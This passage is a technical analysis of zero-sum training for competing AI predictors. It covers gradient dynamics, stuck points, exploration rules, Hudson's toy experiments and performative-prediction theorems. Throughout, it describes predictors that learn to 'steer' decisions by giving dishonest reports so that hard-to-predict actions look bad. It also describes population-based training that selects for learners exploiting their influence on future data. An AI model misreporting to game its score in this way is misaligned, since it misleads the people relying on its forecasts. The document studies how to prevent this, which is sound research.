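The global result assumes that each prediction has its own parameter, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many predictions. Correcting the report on action 1 therefore also changes the report on action 2, which may get better or worse. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model's current behaviour determines what data it sees next. In its smallest example, a model learns two tasks that share one parameter and pull it in opposite directions. The model often masters one task first and then makes almost no progress for a long time, because it rarely produces useful data about the other. These plateaus largely disappeared when the tasks had separate parameters or when the model explored uniformly. A predictor network under a nearly hard rule also combines shared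 weights with data that depend on its own reports.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that two-layer networks that take turns updating reach an equilibrium of certain zero-sum games with high probability. The networks' width must grow as the cube of the number of training examples. The players' outputs may interact only through a bilinear term, which is added to separate terms with strong curvature. The predictor game has this form if the action probabilities are fixed, but not if they respond to the reports through a softmax.

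Large steps can also prevent convergence. In the two-predictor case, the mean report overshoots further each time if the step size exceeds 1/w(b), which is about 1 for the favoured action. Near 0 and 1, the log score is so steep that much smaller steps overshoot. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses several learners predicting an outcome that their predictions influence. The learners can converge to the best predictions with slow updates, but faster updates can make them unstable and even chaotic in the mathematical sense.

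The calculation also uses exact expected scores, while real training uses one outcome at a time. Suppose a predictor trains against its own copy with steps of 0.1, and action 2 turns out badly once. The report falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and at a temperature of 0.05 the decision maker then takes action 2 only 37 percent as often as before. A lucky outcome would raise the report and make action 2 more frequent, so further outcomes would soon correct the error. Chance errors that make a report too low therefore last longer, and the reports spend more time below the truth than above it. Smaller steps reduce the problem but slow learning. Wood and Dall'Anese (2022), in *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, prove that noisy training of this general kind converges if the steps shrink over time. But they assume that every observation carries information about every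 parameter, and here an observation carries none about the untaken actions.

If the decision maker applies a soft version of the optimistic rule, only the higher report about each action affects the choice. The local result still holds, because the gaps near honesty are as small as before. Farther from honesty, the steering terms no longer cancel. In the example where the reports on action 2 were 0.02 and 0.25, the higher one gets a strong upward push and the lower one gets no steering. This helps in the example because the decision maker takes action 2 more often, so the low report improves sooner, but the calculation does not show that steering under the optimistic rule always helps.

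The most serious gap concerns predictors that stay unequal. Suppose the rival reports 0.5 for action 1 but, for lack of data or capacity, can never do better than 0.45 for action 2. The first predictor starts out honest and follows the full gradient of the Brier score, and the decision maker chooses by a softmax on the mean reports with a temperature of 0.05. The first predictor's advantage on action 2 is permanent, so its steering term never vanishes. It settles at about 0.48 for action 1 and 0.36 for action 2, and the decision maker takes the worse action in 16 percent of decisions instead of 5 percent. An even more misleading pair of reports, 0 for action 1 and 0.35 for action 2, would score about four times as well against this rival. Small steps from an honest start do not reach that pair, because every path to it passes through reports that score worse than honest ones.

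## When the best-looking action is always taken

The calculation so far relies on a decision rule whose probabilities change smoothly with the reports. Hudson's main theorem uses a hard rule, under which a small change to a report almost never changes the action. After talking with Caspar Oesterheld, a participant in the online discussion of the original 2023 proposal pointed out that training under this rule has a gradient that only improves the prediction for the action the decision maker currently takes.

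The gradient's steering term contains the rate at which a report changes the action probabilities. Under a hard rule this rate is zero except at a tie, where it is undefined, so full-gradient training is the same as stop-gradient training. The rival's score also has no effect on the gradient, because a predictor's report cannot change that score while the action stays fixed. Two networks trained on the zero-sum score under a hard rule therefore get exactly the same updates as two networks trained separately for accuracy on the same outcomes. The rival affects a predictor's training only through reports that help determine which action the decision maker takes.

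One reassuring consequence is that even a lone predictor cannot learn to steer from a gradient that omits the effect of steering. But training can also stop at a state that the equilibrium theorems rule out.

### A stationary point that is not an equilibrium

Suppose again that a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. Both predictors report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, so the decision maker takes action 2. Their reports on action 2 are correct, so the slope of the score there is zero. Their reports on action 1 are not scored, because that action is not taken. Every gradient is therefore zero, so training stops changing the reports and the decision maker keeps taking the worse action.

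This is not an equilibrium. Under the optimistic rule, a predictor that raised its report on action 1 to just above 0.25 would make the decision maker take action 1. Its expected log score would then be −0.837 against the rival's −0.916, a gain of 0.079. Reporting the true 0.5 would gain 0.223, and any report between 0.25 and 0.8 would yield some gain. But the expected gain is zero for every report from 0.2 up to 0.25, so a method that tests only small changes would not move the report.

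The problem arises even without competition. Under a hard rule, the asymmetric score described earlier makes honesty a single predictor's best policy. With reports of 0.2 and 0.25, that predictor scores 0.0625 on average, compared with 0.25 for honest reports. Its gradient is still zero, so gradient training does not move it toward honest reports.

Whether training gets stuck depends on where it starts. Suppose every initial report is an independent random number between 0 and 1, each report has its own parameter, and training follows the expected Brier score in small steps. Training corrects overrated actions, as it does under a soft rule, but it gets stuck if action 1 initially looks worse than both action 2 and action 2's true value of 0.25. With a single predictor, this happens in 22 percent of starts. With two predictors, it happens in 12 percent if the decision maker averages their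 reports and in 6 percent under the optimistic rule, because both predictors must then underrate action 1.

Training is most likely to get stuck when the mistake does the least harm. If action 2's true value were 0.45, two predictors under the optimistic rule would get stuck in 18 percent of starts, but the decision maker's chance of a good outcome would fall by only 5 percentage points. If the true value were 0.05, that chance would fall by 45 points, but training would get stuck in only 0.25 percent of starts.

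These figures treat every report as separate, but a network uses the same weights to make predictions for many cases. An action that looks bad for one patient may look best for another, and the second patient's result can correct the prediction for the first. This is why programs that always take the best-looking action can do surprisingly well on such problems. Shared weights also make the best-looking action unstable. In a typical run of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Atari video games, one gradient update changes the best-looking action in about 10 percent of situations. This accidental variety probably frees many networks from stuck points. However, it helps little with an action that looks bad in every case, and it depends on the network generalising correctly from the actions that have been tested.

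### How a soft rule gets out

Under a soft rule, the decision maker sometimes takes action 1 even though it looks worse, and the outcomes of that action pull both reports up towards 0.5. As the reports rise, the decision maker takes action 1 more often, so the correction starts slowly and then accelerates. The table uses a softmax, the Brier score, a step size of 0.1 and exact expected gradients, with training starting from the stuck point.

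| Temperature | Initial chance of action 1 | Steps until action 1 looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.67% | 29 |
| 0.005 | 0.0045% | about 1,900 |
| 0.002 | 1 in 72 billion | about 2.4 billion |

The predictors can eventually escape the stuck point at every temperature in the table, but at 0.002 escape takes so long that they remain stuck in practice. A larger initial error slows escape just as a lower temperature does. If both predictors start at 0.05 for action 1 instead of 0.2, escaping at a temperature of 0.01 takes about 55 million steps.

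Training on one decision at a time makes the result depend partly on luck. At a temperature of 0.01, the decision maker first tries action 1 after about 150 decisions on average. If the outcome is good, both reports jump to 0.36 and the problem is solved. If it is bad, they fall to 0.16, and the decision maker takes about 8,100 decisions on average to try action 1 again.

Disagreement between the predictors can speed up the correction of a report that is too low. Suppose one predictor reports 0.22 for action 1 and the other reports 0.20, and the decision maker uses a soft version of the optimistic rule with a temperature of 0.01. The first predictor is more accurate about action 1, so it gains when the decision maker takes that action, and full-gradient training adds an upward steering term to its report. This term is about twice as strong as the accuracy term, so the report climbs about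 three times as fast as it would with stop-gradient training. Hudson suggests that the same mechanism explains why models with slightly different predictions unlearned steering faster in an experiment. As the temperature falls, however, the boost grows only in inverse proportion to it, while the chance of trying action 1 shrinks exponentially. At very low temperatures, the decision maker tries the action so rarely that the boost makes little difference.

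### Setting a minimum probability

Under a softmax, the decision maker tries an action less often the worse it looks, so it rarely tests whether a very low report is wrong. The decision maker can instead take the best-looking action 99 percent of the time and choose completely at random the other 1 percent. With two actions, the worse-looking one then gets 0.5 percent of decisions however bad its report is. From the stuck point, the reports on action 1 pass 0.25 after about 180 steps. If they start at 0.05, they need about 590 steps, compared with 55 million under the softmax at a temperature of 0.01.

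After training has corrected the reports, the random choices lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.125 percentage points. This loss is small, but it grows with the number of actions and with how bad they are. If the same 1 percent of decisions is split among 1,000 actions, each action is chosen at random in one decision in 100,000, and correcting action 1's report from 0.2 to 0.25 takes about 91,000 steps.

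Chen and colleagues work out how small each action's minimum probability can be in a decision market, where experts are paid for improving a shared forecast. Payments are divided by the probability of the action taken, which makes rare actions expensive. An action's minimum probability is therefore its largest possible payment before that division, divided by the decision maker's budget. If that payment is 0.5 and the budget is 50, every action needs a probability of at least 1 percent. The decision maker can still take the favourite 93 percent of the time when there are eight actions, but no decision rule fits the budget when there are more than 100. In training, the budget corresponds to the largest weighted update that the developer can tolerate.

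The method also requires people to keep a promise that they have good reason to break. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must sometimes hire the developer expected to finish late, which they call "simply not credible behavior". *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) makes the point more generally. To get predictions that help them understand a choice, decision makers must sometimes not act on that understanding. The paper instead proposes asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying according to how much the decision maker likes the result. This needs no random choice, and for a broad class of preferences it gives the expert an incentive to recommend the best action. It does not solve the training problem, because a network that always recommends action 2 gets no data on action 1 that could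 correct the recommendation.

Random choices are easier for a developer than for the project manager, because they can stop after training and a program that makes the training decisions will follow its instructions. The developer still needs real outcomes for the bad actions, or a simulation accurate enough to replace them.

### Randomising only among acceptable actions

Hudson reduces the loss from randomising by restricting it to acceptable actions, so the decision maker never has to take one that everybody correctly regards as catastrophic. Equilibrium reports on the remaining actions are still honest.

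Hudson has in mind a developer who is training a second AI system to propose actions. Only one proposal can be carried out at a time, so the developer rewards the others according to their predicted outcomes. If the predictor favours actions that are easy to predict, the second system will learn to propose those. Accurate reports on untaken actions therefore matter even if the decision maker always picks the right action. A stuck report would also lead the second system to stop proposing a good action, making that action even less likely to be tested.

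But the equilibrium result assumes that a predictor can change its report by any amount. Suppose the decision maker randomises among all actions whose reports are at most 0.1 below the favourite's. At the stuck point, the reports are 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, so action 1 is sometimes taken and training improves its reports. If both predictors had started with a report of 0.1 for action 1, the decision maker would never take it, and every gradient would again be zero. This state is not an equilibrium either, because a predictor could gain by reporting the truth, which would make the decision maker sometimes take action 1. Restricting the random choice in this way therefore eliminates dishonest equilibria but can still leave stationary points where training gets stuck.

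A wider margin makes getting stuck less likely, because every predictor must underrate the action by more, but it also requires the decision maker to take worse actions. No fixed margin can distinguish a terrible action from one that two untrained networks wrongly predict to be terrible.

### Testing whatever the predictors disagree about

The disagreement-seeking rule works well at the stuck point. Under this rule, the decision maker takes an action on which the predictions differ whenever there is one. If one predictor raises its report on action 1 from 0.2 to 0.21, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor gains 0.018 in expected log score. The predictor does not have to raise its report past 0.25 in one step, because any disagreement leads to a test. Two separately initialised networks would in practice disagree from the start, so the decision maker would test action 1 immediately.

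The drawback of always taking the best-looking action is the sensitivity to noise mentioned earlier. If two trained networks differ by a thousandth on both actions and the decision maker picks an action at random, the chance of a good outcome is 37.5 percent instead of 50. Hudson contrasts this with the optimistic and averaging rules, under which the decision maker still takes a nearly optimal action when there is a little noise.

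Ignoring small disagreements would restore good decisions, but it would also restore the stuck point. With a tolerance of 0.05, reports of 0.20 and 0.21 count as agreement, and the decision maker goes back to taking action 2. Networks that share an architecture and training data are also likely to share errors, which produce no disagreement. The rule could still be useful during training, with a different rule for deployment. But the decision maker would then take arbitrarily bad actions whenever the predictors disagree about them, which is nearly all the time early in training.

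### Training methods that make larger jumps

The other way to escape is to keep the decision rule and change the training method. One option is to use policy-gradient methods, which try out reports at random. Suppose that, at the stuck point, one predictor's report on action 1 varies around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the other reports stay fixed. The report exceeds 0.25 in about 0.6 percent of decisions, and in those decisions the decision maker takes action 1.

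If a predictor draws a report of 0.26 against a rival that reports 0.2, its relative log score is 0.262 after a good outcome and −0.078 after a bad one. The average is 0.092, so training makes higher reports more likely. This result depends on the zero-sum score. With the ordinary log score, a lone predictor would average −0.824 on this draw, compared with −0.562 when the decision maker takes action 2, so training would make such draws less likely and keep the predictor where it is. Even the true report of 0.5 would score −0.693, which is still below −0.562.

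The random variation is another form of exploration and has a similar drawback. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a draw above 0.25 occurs about once in 3.5 million decisions. With a larger standard deviation, training escapes sooner, but every report is less accurate, and the decision can be wrong when two actions are close. The two predictors also need separate random variation, because the scores of exact copies cancel.

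A random search makes even bigger changes by replacing a report with an entirely new one, which it keeps if the average score improves. A new report on action 1 drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a 55 percent chance of improving the average zero-sum score. A single outcome can't show whether the average has improved, since even the true report loses to the rival's 0.2 whenever the outcome is bad. It takes roughly 40 decisions to distinguish the true report's average gain of 0.223 from luck at the usual two standard errors. This is practical for one number, but in a large network, a random change to the weights alters many predictions at once, and most such changes make the network worse.

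These methods need the zero-sum score because they can find distant reports that score well. Starting from honest reports, a random search with the ordinary log score would eventually find that falsely reporting 0.2 for action 1 raises its score. With the zero-sum score and an honest rival, that false report does not raise its score. So the choice of score matters most for these methods and least for gradient training under a hard rule, where the main danger is getting stuck.

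### Actions that nobody samples

The equilibrium theorems for soft rules require only that every action has some positive probability, however small, so discussions of the mechanism often treat exploration as a question of whether people will keep a commitment to take a terrible action when the random number generator selects it. Another participant in the 2023 discussion replied that this framing assumes that the AI perfectly optimises its training objective. On this view, exploration works because training includes the rare actions often enough to favour models that predict them well. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would achieve nothing, because even over 10²⁴ decisions there would be only about one chance in 10¹⁶ that the action is ever taken.

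In reply, Hudson accepted that training could produce a model that makes dishonest predictions because it has learned a shortcut, which is that people will not choose an action if it predicts that the action will destroy the world. Hudson thought it somewhat more plausible that training produces a model that itself searches for high-scoring predictions, or something close to that. For such a model, a stated probability could matter before anybody acts on it, because the model could include it in its estimate of the expected score. But a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ changes that estimate by far less than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the argument works at all, it needs probabilities large enough that they affect the model's estimate and people honour them.

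Hudson also left open how small the gap in accuracy between two predictors must become in ordinary training before they behave honestly. Gradients should gradually close the gap, but it may be large at first, and for catastrophic actions there may be no data to close it.

For these actions, a false alarm and a missed danger have very different consequences. Suppose both networks predict that a harmless and useful action would be a disaster. The decision maker never takes it, so no outcome contradicts them. This is the most durable form of the stuck point, because neither a soft rule with a realistic temperature nor a small random change to the reports will get the action tested. Either network could gain by reporting honestly, but gradient training gives it no signal to do so.

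If a predictor instead reports that a catastrophic action is safe and attractive, the decision maker takes it, and the outcome corrects the report only after the harm is done. The optimistic rule increases this risk because one mistaken predictor is enough to get the action taken. If each of two predictors independently makes such an error with probability 1 percent, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. Averaging gives some protection, but it also lets a single false alarm suppress a good action. In the two-action example, an honest 0.5 and a false zero average to 0.25, which makes action 1 look no better than action 2.

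Predictions about catastrophic actions must therefore come from generalisation. A developer could train the predictors on many simulated decisions in which a simple program chooses the actions and even the worst outcomes harm nobody. The program can sample every action as often as necessary, and honest reports can have a measurable advantage. The predictors might still learn to be honest only in situations that resemble the simulations, and nobody is willing to take the real actions that would reveal this.

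## Experiments that train predictors against each other

Hudson tested zero-sum training in two small experiments, published alongside the equilibrium theorems. The experiments use a soft decision rule and artificial data, so they avoid the hardest problems with untaken actions. But because they train neural networks, they include the weight sharing between predictions that the gradient calculation leaves out.

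### A decision with eight actions

In the toy environment, the decision maker chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of eight outcomes. Eight numbers describe the context, much as test results describe a patient. A neural network with random weights takes the context and an action as input and outputs the true probability of each outcome. The predictor is another network, which has to learn these probabilities.

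The decision maker has randomly generated preferences. It uses the predictions to calculate each action's expected utility (its average value under those preferences), then chooses an action using a softmax. If there are two sets of predictions, it applies the optimistic rule. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log score.

The gradient includes the effect of the predictions on the decision. Developers would not normally include this effect, because outside a toy environment they would need to know how people respond to each prediction and what would have happened under the actions that people rejected. Hudson includes it as the simplest way to make a small model steer the decision. Including it also makes the test demanding, because each update can reduce the loss directly through steering.

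### Keeping steering out

The first experiment compares three ways of training the predictor. The first uses the ordinary loss alone. The second uses the zero-sum score against a frozen copy that makes identical predictions, which Hudson calls "exact". The third uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it runs, to get two slightly different sets of predictions from the same network. Training then updates the network once for each set while holding the other fixed. Hudson applies dropout to all the models, so that dropout alone cannot explain a difference between them.

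The experiment measures accuracy in two ways. One weights each action by the probability that the decision maker takes it, which is what the ordinary loss rewards. The other gives all eight actions equal weight, so a predictor scores badly on it if it misrepresents some actions to keep the decision maker away from them.

With no intervention, the weighted accuracy rose more than under either zero-sum version. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept rising. The differences between each zero-sum version and no intervention were statistically significant for both accuracy and utility. The sizes of these effects appear only in charts.

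Hudson explains the sharp fall as a process that compounds. If the prediction for an action is inaccurate, the predictor scores badly whenever the decision maker takes that action, so the gradient makes the action look worse. The decision maker then takes it less often, which weakens the correction to the prediction. The gradient also works against updates that would make the prediction more accurate but the action more attractive. The same thing happened with the lone predictor in the two-action calculation.

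Even under the zero-sum versions, the weighted accuracy was slightly higher than the accuracy across all actions. Actions with high expected utility usually have their probability concentrated on outcomes that the decision maker likes, and concentrated distributions are easier to predict, so this difference is not a sign of steering. For example, a perfect forecast has an expected log score of −2.08 if all eight outcomes are equally likely, and −1.33 if one outcome has probability 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each.

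The exact version was bound to avoid steering, because training against an exact copy gives the same updates as stop-gradient training. The dropout version is more informative because its two sets of predictions disagree, so the steering terms do not vanish. Those terms could have trained the network to steer, but they did not. The dropout version performed about as well as the exact one, and therefore about as well as stop-gradient training would have. A developer who could simply stop the gradient would have seen no visible benefit in this experiment from adding a competing predictor.

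### Removing steering that a model has already learned

The second experiment started with a predictor that already steered and compared the two zero-sum versions with stop-gradient training. All three reduced the steering. The exact version behaved like stop-gradient training, as expected from the algebra. The dropout version removed steering faster, levelled off at a higher accuracy and gave the decision maker higher utility.

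The evidence for this advantage is mixed. The dropout version's lead is statistically significant over stop-gradient training but not over the exact version. Those two baselines have nearly identical gradients, so any difference between their results should be mostly due to chance, and there is no good reason to favor the significant comparison. Pooling the two baselines would give a better test.

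There is reason to expect an advantage here that did not appear in the first experiment, because a predictor that has learned to steer makes some actions look so bad that the decision maker rarely takes them, and stop-gradient training then corrects the reports on those actions slowly. In the two-action example with a temperature of 0.05, the lone predictor ended up reporting 0 for action 1 and about 0.27 for action 2. Starting from those reports, stop-gradient training with a step size of 0.1 needs about 90 steps to raise the report on action 1 to 0.25. If both reports start at 0, it needs five steps, because the decision maker initially takes each action half the time.

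Hudson has given two explanations of how dropout speeds this up. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson speculates that the decision maker selects a wider range of actions during training. In the 2025 version, Hudson speculates that the predictor that is more accurate about an action gains when the decision maker takes that action, and that this gets the gradient "un-stuck". Both could be true, since a push towards a neglected action also widens the range of actions taken.

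The gradient calculation supports the later explanation under the optimistic rule, because steering tends to raise the higher of two predictions when both are too low. Steering also helps when both are too high, since it tends to lower the higher, less accurate prediction.

Most of this help should disappear under the averaging rule. Both sets of predictions then affect the choice equally, so steering raises one and lowers the other. These changes largely cancel because both sets come from the same weights. Averaging also evens out random differences between the sets, which should narrow the range of actions taken. But Hudson observed no major changes after replacing the optimistic rule with averaging. If the dropout version kept its full advantage, neither explanation accounts for it well.

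The dropout version's advantage might come from extra updates. It updates the network once for each set of predictions, so it may have made twice as many updates as the other versions, unless Hudson matched them on this. Extra updates would explain the faster unlearning, but they would explain the higher final accuracy only if the other versions were still improving slowly when training ended. Running the dropout version without the gradient through the decision would help settle this, because it would keep the varied predictions and the extra updates but remove the steering term.

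### Changes to the set-up

Hudson repeated the experiments with several variations and found no major differences. These included averaging the predictions, replacing the log score with the Brier score, using more than two predictors, pretraining the model on historical data, and having the decision maker choose only among actions whose expected utility was above the median.

The above-median check most closely resembles the problem of untaken actions, because it excludes about half the actions in each decision and nothing corrects the predictions about those actions in that context. In the two-action example, a rule like this could leave training stuck with a good action permanently excluded. The toy networks apparently avoided this, probably because shared weights carried over corrections from contexts where the same action was above the median.

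Adding more predictors is a weaker test than it sounds, because the predictors are dropout samples of one network. In the calculation, three separate predictors could get stuck because their reports on the same action were far apart, and samples of one network are unlikely to disagree that much.

Hudson's list of checks also omits the softmax's temperature, the most important factor in the calculation. Honesty is much easier to learn when the softmax often selects every action than when it nearly always selects the top-ranked one. The experiments therefore support zero-sum training with a fair amount of exploration, but provide little evidence about training with a nearly deterministic decision rule.

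### One network on both sides

In both zero-sum versions, one network plays both predictors. This is possible because both have the same kind of score, and it removes the need to train a second model. It also addresses a weakness acknowledged in the original 2023 proposal, that competition can fail if one model is consistently better than the other. One reader suggested randomly perturbing the inputs or internal activity of a single model, much as dropout does, so that neither copy has a predictable advantage.

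This makes the design safer but removes one of the main difficulties the experiments might have tested. The original proposal called for comparing different ways of generating the two models, including models with unequal starting ability, to see how the gap between them changes during training. It illustrates the danger with two predictors of film ratings, one of which always predicts zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other can then raise its relative score by steering viewers towards that film. Dropout does not give one predictor a persistent blind spot like this, because the two samples are equally likely to make any given error.

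Competition does nothing to prevent steering until the rival starts to learn. Suppose one network has already learned a good deal, while its separately trained rival still gives each of the eight outcomes a probability of one eighth. The rival's log score is −2.08 whatever the decision maker does and whatever happens next. Subtracting this constant from the better network's score does not change the gradient, so the better network gets exactly the updates that the ordinary loss would give it with the same decision maker. A rival that is only somewhat worse provides some protection, but nobody has measured how much in a trained network.

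In a project report on the funding platform Manifund, Hudson states that the results held even when predictors had access to different information. Neither version of the paper lists a separate check of this. Both treat the dropout experiment as evidence about such predictors, because its two sets of predictions disagree. But these disagreements are random and temporary, so they cannot show what happens when one predictor has information that the other never gets.

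Hudson points out that private information matters less if developers also use two dropout samples of one model. But the experiments then support only that design, so developers could not assume the same result for two independently built models.

No one seems to have published a replication since then with separate networks, real data or a larger model. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers, lists two publications by Hudson: the 2023 paper with Oesterheld and colleagues on scoring rules, and the 2025 paper that contains these experiments.

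### When training produces steering at all

Hudson's toy models steered because their training followed the gradient through the decision. Most developers would leave out that part of the gradient, but Hudson lists four other ways steering could arise. A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to. Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might favour predictors that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might begin to steer once its predictions can affect events. And developers might one day build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradient updates.

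*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides experimental evidence for the selection route. It studies learners that can improve their performance by changing the data they will see next. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

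To find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a simple task in which a learner predicts two random numbers and is trained on squared error. Both numbers have an average of zero, and the second has a variance of 1. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 for the second number adds 0.25 to the expected loss, so making the first number predictable this way lowers the long-run loss if the first number's variance is normally above 0.25.

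Ordinary gradient descent passed this test, because each update improves only the current prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss stayed the same, but many learners now predicted more than 0.5 for the second number. A learner that predicts more than 0.5 probably did so in the previous round too, so its loss is low when the method compares the learners, and the method copies it.

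A rough calculation shows why gradient descent alone is so unlikely to find this strategy. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.001 and one sample per update, a trained prediction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.5 is about 16 standard deviations away. At a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction would exceed 0.5 about 16 percent of the time. Population-based training can change the learning rate. It can also copy a learner that happened to start above 0.5, even if there is only one.

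A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The learner is supposed to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. A simple policy-gradient learner did so, but adding population-based training again led it to cooperate.

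Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes produced cooperation without any selection between learners, and some learners ended up cooperating almost 90 percent of the time. The method estimates the reward from each choice using the rewards that followed that choice in the past. After a long run of cooperation, the estimated reward for cooperating is fairly high because the learner has been benefiting from its own earlier cooperation. A learner set to ignore the future can therefore still take advantage of its effects on the future. This matters for predictors because, even if a developer leaves the steering term out of the gradient, another part of the training method may still introduce it.

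Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each usually moved on before it could benefit from a change it had caused. This worked in both simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

Zero-sum scoring would work differently because the rival would get the same benefit. Suppose two learners share one copy of the prediction task, and a prediction above 0.5 by either learner removes the first number's variance, normally 1, for both. Under ordinary loss, a learner that predicts 0.51 for the second number has an expected loss of 1.26, compared with 2 if both learners predict zero. Under zero-sum scoring against an honest rival, it does worse by 0.26, because the rival also benefits from the easier first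 number without the added loss from a false prediction on the second.

For zero-sum training to work in a population of learners, the relative score has to decide which learners get copied as well as how each one is updated. If developers train pairs of predictors on the zero-sum score but then keep the model with the best ordinary accuracy, they are again selecting for steering. The learners also have to face the same environment, whereas population-based training often gives each learner its own. Hudson's experiments test neither condition. Hudson has suggested using population-based training to produce a predictor that steers, then training another AI system on its predictions to see whether that system learns to favour predictable outcomes. That experiment would demonstrate the problem, and repeating it with the zero-sum score would test whether the score prevents it.

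Hudson considers search the most plausible and most dangerous route to steering, so does not expect experiments like these, even with larger models, to reveal much about goal-directed AI systems. On this view the theorems are the main result, because they describe what a system would do if it deliberately maximised its score. The small networks in the experiments only had to map a context and an action to probabilities, and nothing suggests that they searched for high-scoring predictions. But the theorems apply to a searching model only if it has learned to maximise the zero-sum score. A model that learned to maximise ordinary accuracy would still have a reason to steer, even after training against a rival.

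## Theorems about retraining on data that predictions have changed

Competing predictors are one example of models whose predictions change the data on which developers later retrain them. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt formalized this situation in 2020, and many theorems have followed. Nearly all of these theorems use ordinary loss instead of the zero-sum score. They still apply to some competing predictors, because training against an exact copy, or under a hard decision rule, gives the same updates as stop-gradient training on ordinary loss.

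### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining it on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

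For a forecast of a single event, let f(p) be the actual chance of the event when the predictor announces p. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper score the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones, where p = f(p). With the sign-reversed Brier score, the stop-gradient is 2(f(p) − p), which always points from the announced chance towards the actual one and is zero only where they match. The full gradient adds the term (2p − 1) · f′(p), which is the score gained by making the event more likely, multiplied by the announcement's effect on the event's chance. This term is usually not zero at an accurate forecast, so full-gradient training moves away from it towards a performatively optimal forecast.

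Treutlein and Hudson describe the difference as one between two games. In the first, one player matches the forecast to the current belief about the event, while the other updates the belief to account for the forecast. The Nash equilibria of this game are the accurate forecasts. In the second, the forecaster moves first and anticipates the update, and the best choice is the performatively optimal forecast.

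The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest loss can be far apart. Suppose a forecast of p makes the actual chance 0.5 + 0.7(p − 0.5), so that a high forecast makes the event more likely and a low one makes it less likely. The only accurate forecast is 50 percent, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100 percent raises the actual chance to 85 percent and lowers the penalty to 0.15. Every other forecast also scores better than the accurate one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable model can have the highest loss, even where retraining reliably converges. This is bad for a company that wants low loss, but a developer who wants honest forecasts has a reason to prefer stability, since the lower loss comes from making the event more predictable.

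Stability is also easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, one only has to retrain a model on the data it caused and see whether it changes. Confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have caused.

A developer who has to use the full gradient could try to choose a score whose optimal forecast is nearly accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is possible for events with two outcomes, if the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit. The required scores penalise the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would make them awkward to train on. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

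### When retraining converges

The basic theorem, from 2020, applies to a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, collects the data it causes and fits the next model to those data alone. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate it in terms of three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The curvature γ sets how steeply, at the least, the loss rises on either side of its minimum. If εβ/γ is below one, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining reduces the parameters' distance from it by at least a fixed proportion.

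For a single forecast under the Brier penalty, β and γ are both 2, so only the sensitivity matters, and the theorem requires that a ten-point change in the forecast move the actual chance by less than ten points. In the bank run example, each round of retraining multiplies a small error by 0.4 near the accurate forecast of 10 percent, by 0.64 near 90 percent and by 1.225 near 60 percent, which is why training moves away from 60. The theorem does not cover the bank run as a whole, because it implies that only one accurate forecast exists and the bank run has more than one.

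Oesterheld and colleagues show that for stop-gradient training with small steps to converge from a nearby start, the influence must be smaller than the ratio of the score's lowest curvature to its highest at the accurate forecast. This ratio is always 1 for the Brier score. For the log score it depends on the forecast, and is about 0.34 when three outcomes have probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent.

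These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose people counteract a forecast p, so that the actual chance is 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. The accurate forecast is again 50 percent, but the sensitivity is 2. A developer who starts at 55 percent and fits each new forecast to the latest data gets 40, 70, 10 and 100 percent, then alternates between 0 and 100. For the same event, stop-gradient training with a step size of 0.1 goes from 55 to 52 to 50.8 percent and converges, because the small steps prevent the overshoot.

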